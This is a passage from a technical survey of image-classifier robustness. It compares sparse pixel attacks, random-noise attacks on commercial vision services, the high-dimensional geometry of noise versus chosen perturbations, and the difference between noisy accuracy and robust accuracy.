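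*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also introduces gradient-guided random search. This attack draws its swaps from a gradient-based ranking, sets each new colour value to the extreme indicated by the gradient, and keeps a swap only if the true margin falls. The check matters because a full change to a pixel is too large for the gradient to predict its effect reliably. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was −0.09. With a budget of five pixels, the attack reduced accuracy to 6.0%, compared with 17.5% for a variant that accepted every swap.

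| Attack on standard CIFAR-10 networks | Size of the change | Images classified correctly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner | mean of 5.9 pixels | none |
| SparseFool, Modas and colleagues | median of 11 to 13 pixels | label changed on every image |
| σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues | median of 5 entries | none |
| Sparse-RS, in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | at most 5 pixels | 6.8% |
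| Gradient-guided random search, in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | at most 5 pixels | 6.0% |
| Gradient-guided random search, in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | at most 10 pixels | 0.1% |

The early mean of 5.9 pixels is now mainly of historical interest, but later work confirms its order of magnitude. Changing ten chosen pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than 1% of the total, is enough to defeat a standard network almost completely. Impulsive noise at p = 0.05 hits about 51 pixels if it replaces whole pixels and about 146 if it replaces single entries, roughly 9 and 25 times the early mean.

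The ranking of the attacks is less certain. Cinà and colleagues found that SparseFool succeeded on only 57% of images on their standard network, while its developers reported 100% on theirs. Cinà and colleagues' own attack, σ-zero, beat Sparse-RS in tests that counted changed entries and allowed σ-zero 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted changed pixels, allowed 10,000 steps or queries, and found Sparse-RS stronger. With five pixels changed, Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 6.8% and σ-zero to 26.7%. The differences in counting unit and search length probably explain much of this reversal.

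### Random noise against Google Cloud Vision

Hosseini and colleagues used random noise to attack Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labeled uploaded images, detected faces and read text. In April 2017, they tested it through its public website, without access to the model, its training data or its full list of labels.

For each photograph, the researchers recorded the service's answers for the clean image, then added 5% impulse noise and submitted the noisy copy. If any of the answers still fitted, they raised the density by another 5 percentage points and tried again. They counted the attack as a success when the service returned completely different labels, failed to detect a face or failed to read text.

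The mean density at which this happened was 14.25% over 100 ImageNet photographs. The service labeled a teapot "Biology" at 10% noise and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. By 35%, the procedure had succeeded on every photograph. Hiding faces took more noise, with a mean density of 23.8% for 20 pictures of women and 20 of men from another dataset. In an example with printed text, the service found no text at 35% noise, although a person could still read the words easily. Gaussian noise gave similar results once its variance was high enough.

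These are large amounts of noise. The study's formula replaces single entries rather than whole pixels, so a density of 14.25% damages about 37% of all pixels, and 23.8% damages about 56%. The mean might have been somewhat lower with a finer search, since the density rose in steps of 5 percentage points. Each step was also another chance for a failure, so the result at 35% means that every photograph had failed at some density up to 35%, not that a new noisy copy at 35% would always fail. However, the study counted a failure only when the labels were completely different, which is much stricter than requiring a change in the top label.

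Hosseini and colleagues then filtered the noisy images before submitting them. For impulse noise, they used a weighted-average filter, which estimates damaged values from their neighbours. For Gaussian noise, they used a filter that smooths out fine detail. In all cases, the service returned mostly the same results for the restored images as for the originals. One photograph of a gazelle was originally labelled "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%. With 10% noise, the top label was "Ecosystem", and none of the labels related to the animal. After filtering, both original labels returned with the same confidence as before.

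The filter repaired that photograph well but not perfectly. The researchers report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33 decibels, or a typical error of about 6 on the scale from 0 to 255. Noise at 10% causes a typical error of about 47 if the original values are spread evenly. The filter's success suggests that the service could recognise the objects and that the isolated extreme values misled it. A simple step before classification could therefore have blocked this particular attack.

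### Later tests of online services

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, tested Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service, which labelled whole videos. They made a one-minute video showing a single picture of a building throughout. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, all the labels described the car. When they replaced any other frame instead, the labels described only the building. They concluded that the service used only the first frame of each second to label a video.

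Adding 5% impulse noise to those frames was enough to produce entirely irrelevant labels. In a video with 25 frames per second, this alters one frame in 25, and the paper describes the noise as hardly noticeable. Impulse noise was the most effective of the types tested. The noise was random, but its placement depended on what the researchers had learned about the service.

The service was robust when the researchers submitted videos made of ordinary adversarial examples. They had no access to its weights, so they could not have computed those examples against it. They also expected video compression to remove much of the fine adversarial pattern. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random noise is stronger than an adversarial perturbation computed for the classifier under attack.

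In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with 100 photographs of cats. They added salt-and-pepper noise at densities of only 1% to 4% and, with suitable settings, reported attack success rates of about 100% on every service except Amazon's. They suspected that Amazon processed images before classifying them, but could not check.

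Their figures look worse for the services than the 14.25% of the first study, but the standard of success was looser. An attack succeeded if the top label was anything other than "cat", even if other labels still fitted the picture. Microsoft's service also gave the correct label for only 58 of the 100 clean photographs, so up to 42 of its failures may not have been caused by the noise. The tests support the claim that light noise could disturb several services, but not a reliable ranking of them.

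Goodman and Wei could not retrain the commercial models, so they tested defences on their own network, which had four animal classes. Combining varied training images with filtering raised its accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise from 50% to 95%. The tests of the commercial services date from 2017 and 2019 and are not evidence about what the same companies offer now.

### From a random draw to an optimised attack

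Whether random noise counts as an attack depends on how someone uses it. The procedures below are ordered by how much the classifier influences the final image, from least to most.

| Procedure | Information from the classifier | What the procedure selects |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | None | Nothing |
| Repeated draws until one causes an error | The label for each noisy image | One draw out of many |
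| Rising density until the label changes | The label for each noisy image | The density, and the draw that worked |
| Random changes kept only when they help | The scores after each change | The pixels and their new values |
| Gradient-guided changes | The scores and the gradient, which normally requires the weights | The pixels and their new values, with better guesses |

Drawing noise once at random involves no search for a perturbation that fools the classifier. Someone may upload the noisy image to cause harm, but the image is the same whatever their intent.

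Drawing new noise until the classifier gets one noisy copy wrong is a crude form of search. The attacker selects that copy for its effect, so it is not a typical sample of the noise. With enough attempts, even a rare failure is likely to occur. However, each draw is independent, so the attacker cannot build on one that nearly succeeded.

The Google Cloud Vision study belongs in the third row. Hosseini and colleagues used the returned labels only to decide whether to stop or add more noise, not to choose which pixels to change. They set no numerical limit on the noise density. At p = 1, nothing of the original image is left, so a search that keeps raising the density will almost certainly succeed eventually. The effective limit was that a person should still recognise the content. Hosseini and colleagues describe the objects in their noisy images as easily recognisable, but give no measurements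 from human observers.

A search needs far fewer attempts when it keeps only the changes that help, because it can build on partial success. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attack by equal amounts. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten helpful ones among them. A random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel on average, so an attacker who keeps drawing random sets would need about 70 million attempts or more. An attacker who swaps one pixel at a time and keeps every improvement needs about 300. In a real network, pixels interact and differ in their effects, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how many attempts an actual attack would need.

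Adding the gradient can help an attack much less than adding this feedback. With a budget of five pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 network, using the gradient lowered the remaining accuracy only from 6.8% to 6.0%. The difference was larger on some networks trained to resist other attacks, reaching 7.8 percentage points with a budget of 20 pixels. With thousands of queries, an attacker who can see the scores may therefore do nearly as well as one who knows all the weights, at least against an ordinary classifier of small images.

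Hosseini and colleagues call their noisy images a form of adversarial example, which they define as a modified input that the classifier labels differently although a person would still recognise its original content. They also argue that complete randomness makes the attack more serious in practice, since it requires no knowledge of the learning algorithm. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter may be satisfied with such a simple method.

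The argument against calling random noise an adversarial perturbation is that this definition ignores how the change came about. It would also cover a photograph spoiled by a faulty sensor, as long as a classifier mislabelled it and a person did not, even though no adversary was involved and no one had looked for the classifier's weakest point. The label can also mislead readers about a measurement. A density of 14.25% is the average amount of random noise it took to make the service fail. A reader who took it for the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation would greatly overestimate the service's resistance to someone who chooses the pixels.

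The Google study can fairly be called a "random-noise attack", since the researchers deliberately used noise to defeat a service and adjusted the noise density based on the service's responses. The term "adversarial perturbation" is better kept for changes chosen to fool a particular classifier within a stated limit.

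## Why random noise must be larger than a chosen perturbation

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier can mislabel an image after a chosen perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5, yet it often labels the image correctly after random perturbations many times larger. Most of this difference comes from high-dimensional geometry, and a two-class linear classifier is enough to derive the effect.

### The linear case

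Let g(x) = w·x + b be the score of the true class minus the score of the other class. The vector w holds one weight for each of the d entries of x, and w·x is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights. The classifier is right when g(x) is positive, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0. Rescaling the scores so that w has length 1 doesn't change any label, and it makes g(x) the L2 distance from x to the boundary.

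A change r moves g by w·r = ‖r‖ cos θ, where ‖r‖ is the L2 norm of r and θ is the angle between r and w. An attacker who knows w can choose r to point in the opposite direction, so that cos θ = −1 and g falls by ‖r‖.

For a random direction, cos θ is usually close to zero. The squares of the d coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d. This includes the square of the coordinate along w, which is cos θ. A random change therefore typically moves g by about 1/√d of the change's length, and is as likely to move it away from the boundary as towards it.

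In an image with four entries, each with a weight of ½, lowering every entry by 0.1 is a change of length 0.2 and lowers g by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If each entry instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the four contributions of ±0.05 partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift in g is 0.1, half as much. In a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights on all 3,072 entries, moving every entry by 0.03 in the chosen direction lowers g by 1.66, while moving each entry up or down by 0.03 at random typically shifts g by 0.03. The ratio is √3,072, or about 55.

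If the boundary is 0.2 away, a chosen change of length 0.2 reaches it. A random change must have a length of about 11 before it typically shifts the image 0.2 toward or away from the boundary, and even then only about 16% of such changes cross it.

### Changes that are partly random

Fawzi and colleagues prove a theorem that covers random noise, fully chosen perturbations and the cases in between. They pick a random subspace of m dimensions, which contains all combinations of m random directions, and look for the shortest change inside it that alters the label. When m = 1, an attacker can choose only how far to move along one random line, and when m = d, the attacker can make any change.

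If an attacker can change an image only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, a linear classifier's weight vector w helps the attacker only through its component in that subspace, which is about √(m/d) times as long as w. The shortest adversarial change in the subspace is therefore about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, this factor is ten. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 0.2 from the boundary, an attacker confined to 31 random directions, about 1% of d, would need a change of length about 2, which is still far shorter than impulsive noise at p = 0.05. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore be dangerous if an attacker can optimise the small part that is not.

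The guarantee is precise for large m and loose for a single direction (m = 1). For ten classes, with a probability of at least 78%, the required length is between 0.87 and 1.17 times the √(d/m) prediction at m = 250, but between 0.26 and 165 times the prediction at m = 1. Some looseness is unavoidable because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem assumes a limit on the curvature of the boundary. At each point of a pairwise boundary, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side. They define the curvature as 1/r, where r is the smallest such radius over both sides and all points of the boundary. A flat boundary has zero curvature, and a sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R. The theorem holds if the curvature times the distance to the boundary is at most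 about 0.2 × m/d for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The √(d/m) rule then still holds, with slightly wider constants.

This condition is strict. With a boundary 0.2 away and m = 1, the radius would have to be at least 3,072, while the whole space of CIFAR-10 images is only 55 across from corner to corner. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers instead of measuring the curvature in high dimensions, which is hard. In these slices, the boundaries were nearly flat except where several classes meet. The condition does not apply there because it concerns one pair of classes at a time.

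The experiments matched the rule better than such a strict condition would suggest. On LeNet, a small early convolutional network, Fawzi and colleagues compared the shortest change in a random subspace with the √(d/m) prediction for 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the average was 1.01 times the prediction when the subspace had a quarter of all dimensions, and 1.10 times when it had a hundredth. For two larger networks on ImageNet, the averages were within 4% of the prediction. These averages go no lower than m = d/100, so they do not test the √d factor for a single random direction.

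Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace that was not random in the theorem's sense, using shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It had one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of these words too faint to see changed the classifier's label.

### Other noise distributions

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extend the analysis to Gaussian noise with any correlation between entries, and to noise drawn uniformly from all changes r whose Lq size is at most a given radius. The Lq size of r is (Σ|rᵢ|^q)^(1/q), which is the L1 size at q = 1, the L2 size at q = 2, and tends to the L∞ size as q grows. They find the smallest radius at which a small share of the draws, such as 1.5%, changes the label, and divide it by the Lq size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

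For a linear classifier, this ratio is proportional to

d^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1.

At q = 2 the ratio is again √d. If w points in a random direction, the ratio remains of order √d for every q above 1, but at q = 1 it grows like √(2d ln d), because an attacker with a limit on the L1 size can put the whole change into the entry with the largest weight. For 3,072 entries, √(2d ln d) is about 222, while √d is about 55.

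The extension to neural networks assumes that the boundary near an image lies between two close, parallel flat surfaces. Unlike the condition of Fawzi and colleagues, this assumption allows the boundary to have sharp corners, as it does in many networks. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, then used it to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were close for every q they tested.

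Their test of unevenly distributed noise is more relevant to impulsive noise. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels and kept its total strength the same for every image, so the noise was concentrated in a few places when an image had few such pixels. The theory predicted that the noise would have to be between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the adversarial perturbation to change the label in 15% of draws. This was roughly true across 30,000 ImageNet images, although images with many white pixels sometimes required more noise than predicted. Concentrating noise of a given L2 size on a few pixels did not, on its own, make it much more harmful.

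Franceschi and colleagues describe the case q = 1 as a model of salt-and-pepper noise, but the resemblance is limited. A uniform draw under an L1 limit changes every entry, and in a CIFAR-10 image the largest change is usually about nine times the average change. Impulsive noise at p = 0.05 changes only 5% of the entries, by about 20 times the average change over all entries. The direction of the noise also depends on the image, since a black entry can only become brighter. The theorems therefore do not cover impulsive noise, and the linear case needs its own calculation.

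### Impulsive noise in the linear case

When impulsive noise replaces single entries, the entries change independently, so the variances of their effects on g add. Each entry contributes its squared weight times the variance of its change. That variance is about p/3 if the values in the image are evenly spread. The squared weights sum to 1, so the standard deviation of the shift in g is about √(p/3) for any direction of w.

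This gives 0.13 at p = 0.05 and 0.26 at p = 0.2, the same as dividing the L2 sizes of 7.2 and 14.3 by 55. Because the number of entries cancels out, a larger image increases the L2 size of impulsive noise of the same density but leaves the spread in g unchanged. High dimension therefore explains why the noise is so much larger than a chosen perturbation with the same effect, but it does not make a classifier immune to noise of a fixed density.

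Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away, which is plausible for an ordinary network. If no small group of weights dominates, the shift in g roughly follows a bell curve, and the noise crosses the boundary in about 6% of draws at p = 0.05 and 22% at p = 0.2. A chosen change of length 0.2 crosses it every time. Noise that replaces whole pixels can make the spread of g up to √3 times as large if a pixel's three colour values have similar weights, because their effects then add up instead of partly cancelling.

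The estimate leaves out the loss of contrast. For a linear classifier, the average of g after the noise is exactly

(1 − p) · g(x) + p · g(grey),

where "grey" is an image with every entry at 0.5. If the grey image lies on the boundary, fading at p = 0.05 lowers the average only from 0.20 to 0.19. If it lies more than 3.8 inside the region of the wrong class, fading alone brings the average across the boundary. With evenly spread values, the grey image is about 16 away from x, so this is possible, but it depends on the classifier.

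Filters in a network also respond to many specks in the same way. On a patch at 0.4, the detail filter with weights of 8 and −1 outputs 4.8 at a white speck and −0.6 at each of its eight neighbours. For a black speck, it outputs −3.2 at the speck and 0.4 at each neighbour. Both sets of outputs sum to zero. But most convolutional networks set negative outputs to zero before the next layer, so the white speck adds 4.8, the black speck adds 3.2, and the effects of 154 specks accumulate instead of cancelling. Later layers may compensate for this, so the example does not predict how often a real network fails.

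The boundary's curvature could raise or lower the estimate. Noise of length 7.2 extends 36 times the assumed boundary distance of 0.2, and a boundary that looks flat within 0.2 of the image may curve a lot over the longer distance.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The linear formula also works in reverse, and gives the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this argument for Gaussian noise. If the boundary is flat and a share μ of noisy copies of an image cross it, its distance from the clean image is

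−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the probability below it. For μ = 1% this point is −2.33, so an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away.

The number of entries, d, doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. With three entries, the noise would be about 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the boundary. With 3,072 entries, it is about 5.5 long, more than 20 times that distance.

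| Error rate in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 | Distance from the clean image to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |

Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the boundary, which is still within the common L2 limit of 0.5. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with strong noise of σ = 0.6, a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to withstand every change of length 5. Real networks have far higher error rates. One that they trained on noise with σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy CIFAR-10 test images.

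Researchers tested the formula by finding the noise level at which each test image had an error rate of 1%, then searching for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on Gaussian noise, using both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The match is approximate because an attack finds only an upper bound on the true distance, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

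Single images show more variation. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as one breed of dog, so the formula puts that class at a distance of 0.25. A targeted attack reached the class at 0.19, but an untargeted attack found another class only 0.024 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as "frog". The formula gives a distance of 0.11, although Ford and colleagues report 0.081, and their attack reached the class at 0.16.

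They also averaged a large number of noisy copies that a network had misclassified. With σ = 0.05, each copy was about 2.8 from the clean image. The average was only 0.33 away, but the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels most of the noise that differs between copies and keeps what the failures have in common. This supports the idea that many of these failures cross the same nearby part of the decision boundary.

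The estimate of the distance from the clean image depends on the boundary being flat. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. Ford and colleagues estimated the median from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that all five of their networks were close to the limit. At the same error rate, the errors could therefore not have been much farther from the noisy copies.

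One network they examined does not fit the flat-boundary account. Adversarial training on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, had made it robust to small L∞ changes, apparently by teaching it to treat each pixel as either dark or bright. But it did worse in noise than an ordinary network, with 27.5% accuracy compared with 81.4% under pepper noise at p = 0.2. Greater resistance to small chosen changes therefore does not always bring greater resistance to impulsive noise.

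The evidence linking noise errors to nearby adversarial errors is good for Gaussian noise on ordinary networks, but much weaker for impulsive noise. Ford and colleagues drew a few two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an adversarial error and an error found with pepper noise, and described them as showing the same phenomenon. A few slices cannot establish a numerical relationship between error rate and distance.

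### Counting changed entries

A general bound for impulsive noise follows from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent random values. Let y be a noisy copy of an image with n entries, each replaced independently. Let h(y) be the smallest number of entries that must change to turn y into an error, counting only errors that the noise could itself produce. Changing one entry of y changes h by at most 1. Under this condition, McDiarmid's inequality is

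P(h ≤ mean of h − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

If y is already an error, h is 0. Setting t equal to the mean of h therefore bounds the error rate μ:

μ ≤ exp(−2 × (mean of h)² / n), so the mean of h is at most √(n ln(1/μ) / 2).

For n = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is √(3,072 × 4.61 / 2) ≈ 84. On average, changing at most 84 entries of a noisy image is enough to cause an error. This result needs no assumption about the classifier or the shape of its boundary. If the noise replaces whole pixels, the independent units are the 1,024 pixels, and the bound is about 49 pixels.

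The 84 changes start from the noisy image, so errors under impulsive noise do not by themselves imply that the clean image has a small adversarial perturbation. For example, a classifier could fail exactly when more than 182 entries differ from the clean image. At p = 0.05, the noise replaces about 154 entries on average and more than about 182 in 1% of copies, so this classifier's error rate is about 1%. A typical noisy copy is about 29 changes from an error, but an attacker who starts from the clean image must change 183 entries.

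The bound is also much weaker than the Gaussian one. In the Gaussian example, the distance to an error is about one twenty-fourth of the length of the noise. Here, 84 changes are more than half as many as the noise makes at p = 0.05. If each change moves an entry across the full scale, their L2 size is √84 ≈ 9.2, which is longer than the noise. At p = 0.01, two independent noisy copies differ in only about 61 entries on average, so the bound is of little use. Sparse attacks on ordinary networks find errors within about five entries of the clean image. These errors are so close because of how those networks respond to pixels, not because of a limit that applies to every classifier.

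### Stable in noise but open to attack

A classifier can have a low error rate in random tests even when there are errors nearby and the boundary is flat. If noise at σ = 0.1 causes an error once in a thousand draws, there is about a 14% chance that 2,000 draws will produce no errors, although the boundary is only 0.31 away. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that seem stable but have this weakness.

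They prove that if a flat boundary is at distance D from an image, and a random change comes uniformly from a ball of radius R around it, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball whose radius R is ten times the distance D to the boundary, the limit is about one in ten million. The limit shrinks exponentially as the number of entries d grows, if R/D stays fixed. Noise of a fixed strength per entry behaves differently because its L2 size grows with √d, as does the L2 size of impulsive noise of a fixed density.

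Sutton and colleagues also show that this protection depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. In one of their models, the two classes fill the two halves of a ball, and the boundary is the flat surface between them. As the dimension grows, the distance from most points to that surface shrinks at the same rate as the shift from a random change. The chance of a random error therefore doesn't tend to zero, and random tests can detect the weakness. With a small but definite gap, random tests miss the weakness, but a chosen change longer than the gap can still cause an error.

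The CIFAR-10 experiments used a separate small convolutional network trained on each of the 45 pairs of classes. On average, these networks classified 94.1% of test images correctly. The attack computed the gradient of the loss once for each image and searched along the gradient direction up to an L2 size of 5. It succeeded on an average of 79.5% of the correctly classified test images, and the mean L2 size of the successful changes ranged from 0.35 to 1.47 across the pairs.

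For each image on which the attack had worked, they then tried 2,000 random changes at each of several multiples of the attack's length. An image failed if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label. Across the nine pairs of neighbouring classes in the dataset's order, the median share of test images that failed was 0.17% at twice the attack's length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. Images that failed usually did so on only a small share of the random changes. For example, an attack of length 1.94 changed the label of one cat picture, but only 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 did so.

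The 40.57% is far higher than expected from a flat boundary at the attack's distance. With a chance of one in ten million per draw, 2,000 draws would produce an error for only about one image in 5,000. A likely reason is that the attack searched in a single direction and may have missed a shorter change. If the boundary were really half as far away, about 0.3% of random changes at ten times the attack's length would cross it, and 2,000 draws would almost always include one that did. Curvature could also contribute. Sutton and colleagues also did not clip the noisy images before classifying them, so some entries lay outside the range from 0 to 1.

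They also trained networks on images with random noise to see whether this would remove the weakness. The average test results for the same nine pairs, with training noise that is uniform in each entry, are as follows.

| Noise added in training | Test accuracy on clean images | Correctly classified images open to attack | Mean L2 size of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
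| Up to ±0.1 per entry | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 per entry | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |

Neither noise level made successful attacks rarer, and successful attacks used smaller perturbations on average than without noise. Noise drawn from a ball of radius 3.2 gave almost the same results as the smaller uniform noise. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training on random noise does little against adversarial perturbations, and that large noise reduces accuracy.

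Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, which appears to contradict Sutton and colleagues' result. But the two studies used different networks, noise and measures. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation of length up to 5 along one direction fooled the network. With a limit that large, a modest increase in the distance to the decision boundary might not change the count. Ford and colleagues measured distances only up to 1 and used a stronger attack, so they were more likely to detect a small gain. Neither study trained on impulsive noise.

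## Two measures: accuracy on noisy images and robust accuracy

Take a test set of n images, where image i is xᵢ and its true class is yᵢ. Random noise gives a different picture each time, and the classifier k̂ may label some of these pictures correctly and others wrongly. Let qᵢ be the probability of a correct label,

qᵢ = P(k̂(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ),

where δ is the random change that the noise makes to the image. Noisy accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the test set:

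noisy accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n.

Robust accuracy replaces each probability with a yes-or-no condition. Let S(xᵢ) be the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as every change with an L∞ size of at most 8/255. The number aᵢ is 1 if k̂(xᵢ + r) = yᵢ for every r in S(xᵢ), and 0 if even one allowed change causes an error. Then

robust accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n.

Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly with probability q = 1, 0.999 and 0.4 under random noise, and the threat model allows exactly the changes that the noise can make. Accuracy on noisy images is the mean of q, about 80%. Robust accuracy is 33%, because an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change. The second image fails this test, as the third does, even though only one noise draw in a thousand causes an error.

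*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* makes the same distinction between average-case performance on corruptions and worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. The average is taken over a distribution meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Accuracy on noisy images therefore depends on the probability distribution of the noise, and changes if the noise density goes from 5% to 10%. Robust accuracy depends on which changes the threat model allows, regardless of how likely they are.

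### When one measure bounds the other

If the noise always stays inside the allowed set, robust accuracy cannot exceed noisy accuracy. When aᵢ = 1, the classifier is right after every allowed change, including every change the noise can make, so qᵢ = 1. When aᵢ = 0, qᵢ is at least 0. In both cases aᵢ ≤ qᵢ, and averaging over the images gives the result.

A network's accuracy on noisy images can be much higher than its robust accuracy. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on images with noise drawn uniformly from all changes of L∞ size at most 8/255. The network labelled 91.31% of these images correctly, but only 1.25% when projected gradient descent was used to choose the changes within the same limit.

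A weaker inequality holds when the noise sometimes leaves the allowed set. If it stays inside with probability at least 1 − η for every image, then

(1 − η) × robust accuracy ≤ noisy accuracy.

This inequality is useless for impulsive noise and the L∞ limit of 8/255. The noise stays inside the limit only if no replaced entry moves by more than 0.031. At p = 0.05, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is about 1 in 10⁶⁶, so the inequality shows only that noisy accuracy is at least about 10⁻⁶⁶ times robust accuracy.

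Two artificial classifiers show that, in this case, a classifier can be almost perfect on one measure and fail almost completely on the other. The first makes an error exactly when at least one entry of a test image has changed by more than 0.5. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100%, but its noisy accuracy is practically zero because impulsive noise at p = 0.05 almost always changes at least one entry by that much. The second makes an error exactly when more than half of the entries have changed. Impulsive noise at this density almost never changes that many, so its noisy accuracy is practically 100%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%, since an attacker can make it fail on every image by shifting every entry by only 0.01.

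Noisy accuracy is also little guide to how a network handles changes much smaller than the noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain this for Gaussian noise, whose length in high dimensions is nearly always close to σ√d. They trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05. Its average loss was lowest near that noise level and rose as the noise became weaker. Similarly, impulsive noise at p = 0.05 practically never replaces as few as ten entries, so even perfect noisy accuracy would not show whether ten replacements can change the network's prediction.

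Enlarging the allowed set to include every possible outcome of impulsive noise, in order to restore the inequality, would limit robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set to 10% for any classifier. The noise can replace every entry, so any image can become completely black. The classifier gives the black image one label, which is correct for only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. If the classifier gives different labels to two images made up entirely of zeros and ones, robust accuracy is exactly zero, since every test image could turn into either of them. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case, however improbable, even though at p = 0.05 an image with no black entries turns completely black only about once in 10⁴⁹²¹ draws.

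The two measures can be compared meaningfully if the number of replacements is capped. At p = 0.05, only about one noisy copy in 10,000 has more than 200 replaced entries. Robust accuracy against an attacker who may set any 200 entries to 0 or 1 therefore cannot exceed noisy accuracy by more than about 0.01 percentage points. For an ordinary network, however, changing ten chosen pixels, or 30 entries, already reduces accuracy to about 0.1%, so the bound guarantees only that noisy accuracy is no lower than some number close to zero.

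### Two classifiers with 95% noisy accuracy

Suppose classifier A misclassifies the same 5% of images under every noise draw and classifies the rest correctly, while classifier B fails on 5% of the noise draws for each image. Both have a noisy accuracy of 95%.

Now suppose an attacker may draw independent noise up to 100 times for each image, see the result each time and keep any copy that causes an error. For A, the extra attempts change nothing, and accuracy stays at 95%. For B, the attack fails on an image only if the classifier is right on all 100 copies, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

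| Draws per image | A: images that survive | B: images that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 50 | 95% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% |

For any classifier, the expected share of images classified correctly on all of m independent draws is the average of qᵢᵐ. This average lies between Nᵐ and N, where N is the noisy accuracy. A and B are the two extremes. A third classifier that never fails on half of the images and fails on 10% of draws for each of the rest also has a noisy accuracy of 95%, but it classifies 50% of the images correctly on all of 100 draws.

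A test with one noisy copy per image cannot distinguish these classifiers. The benchmark of common corruptions has this limitation, since it contains one copy of each image for each corruption and severity. Two independent copies are enough to distinguish A from B, because A is right on both copies for 95% of images and B for 0.95² = 90.25%.

Even thousands of random changes to an image may reveal little about the worst case. Sutton and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet, and a gradient attack changed the label of 94.2% of the images. For each of these, they tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the successful attack. These random changes altered the label of only 2.5% of the images.

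### Sampling an average and searching for a worst case

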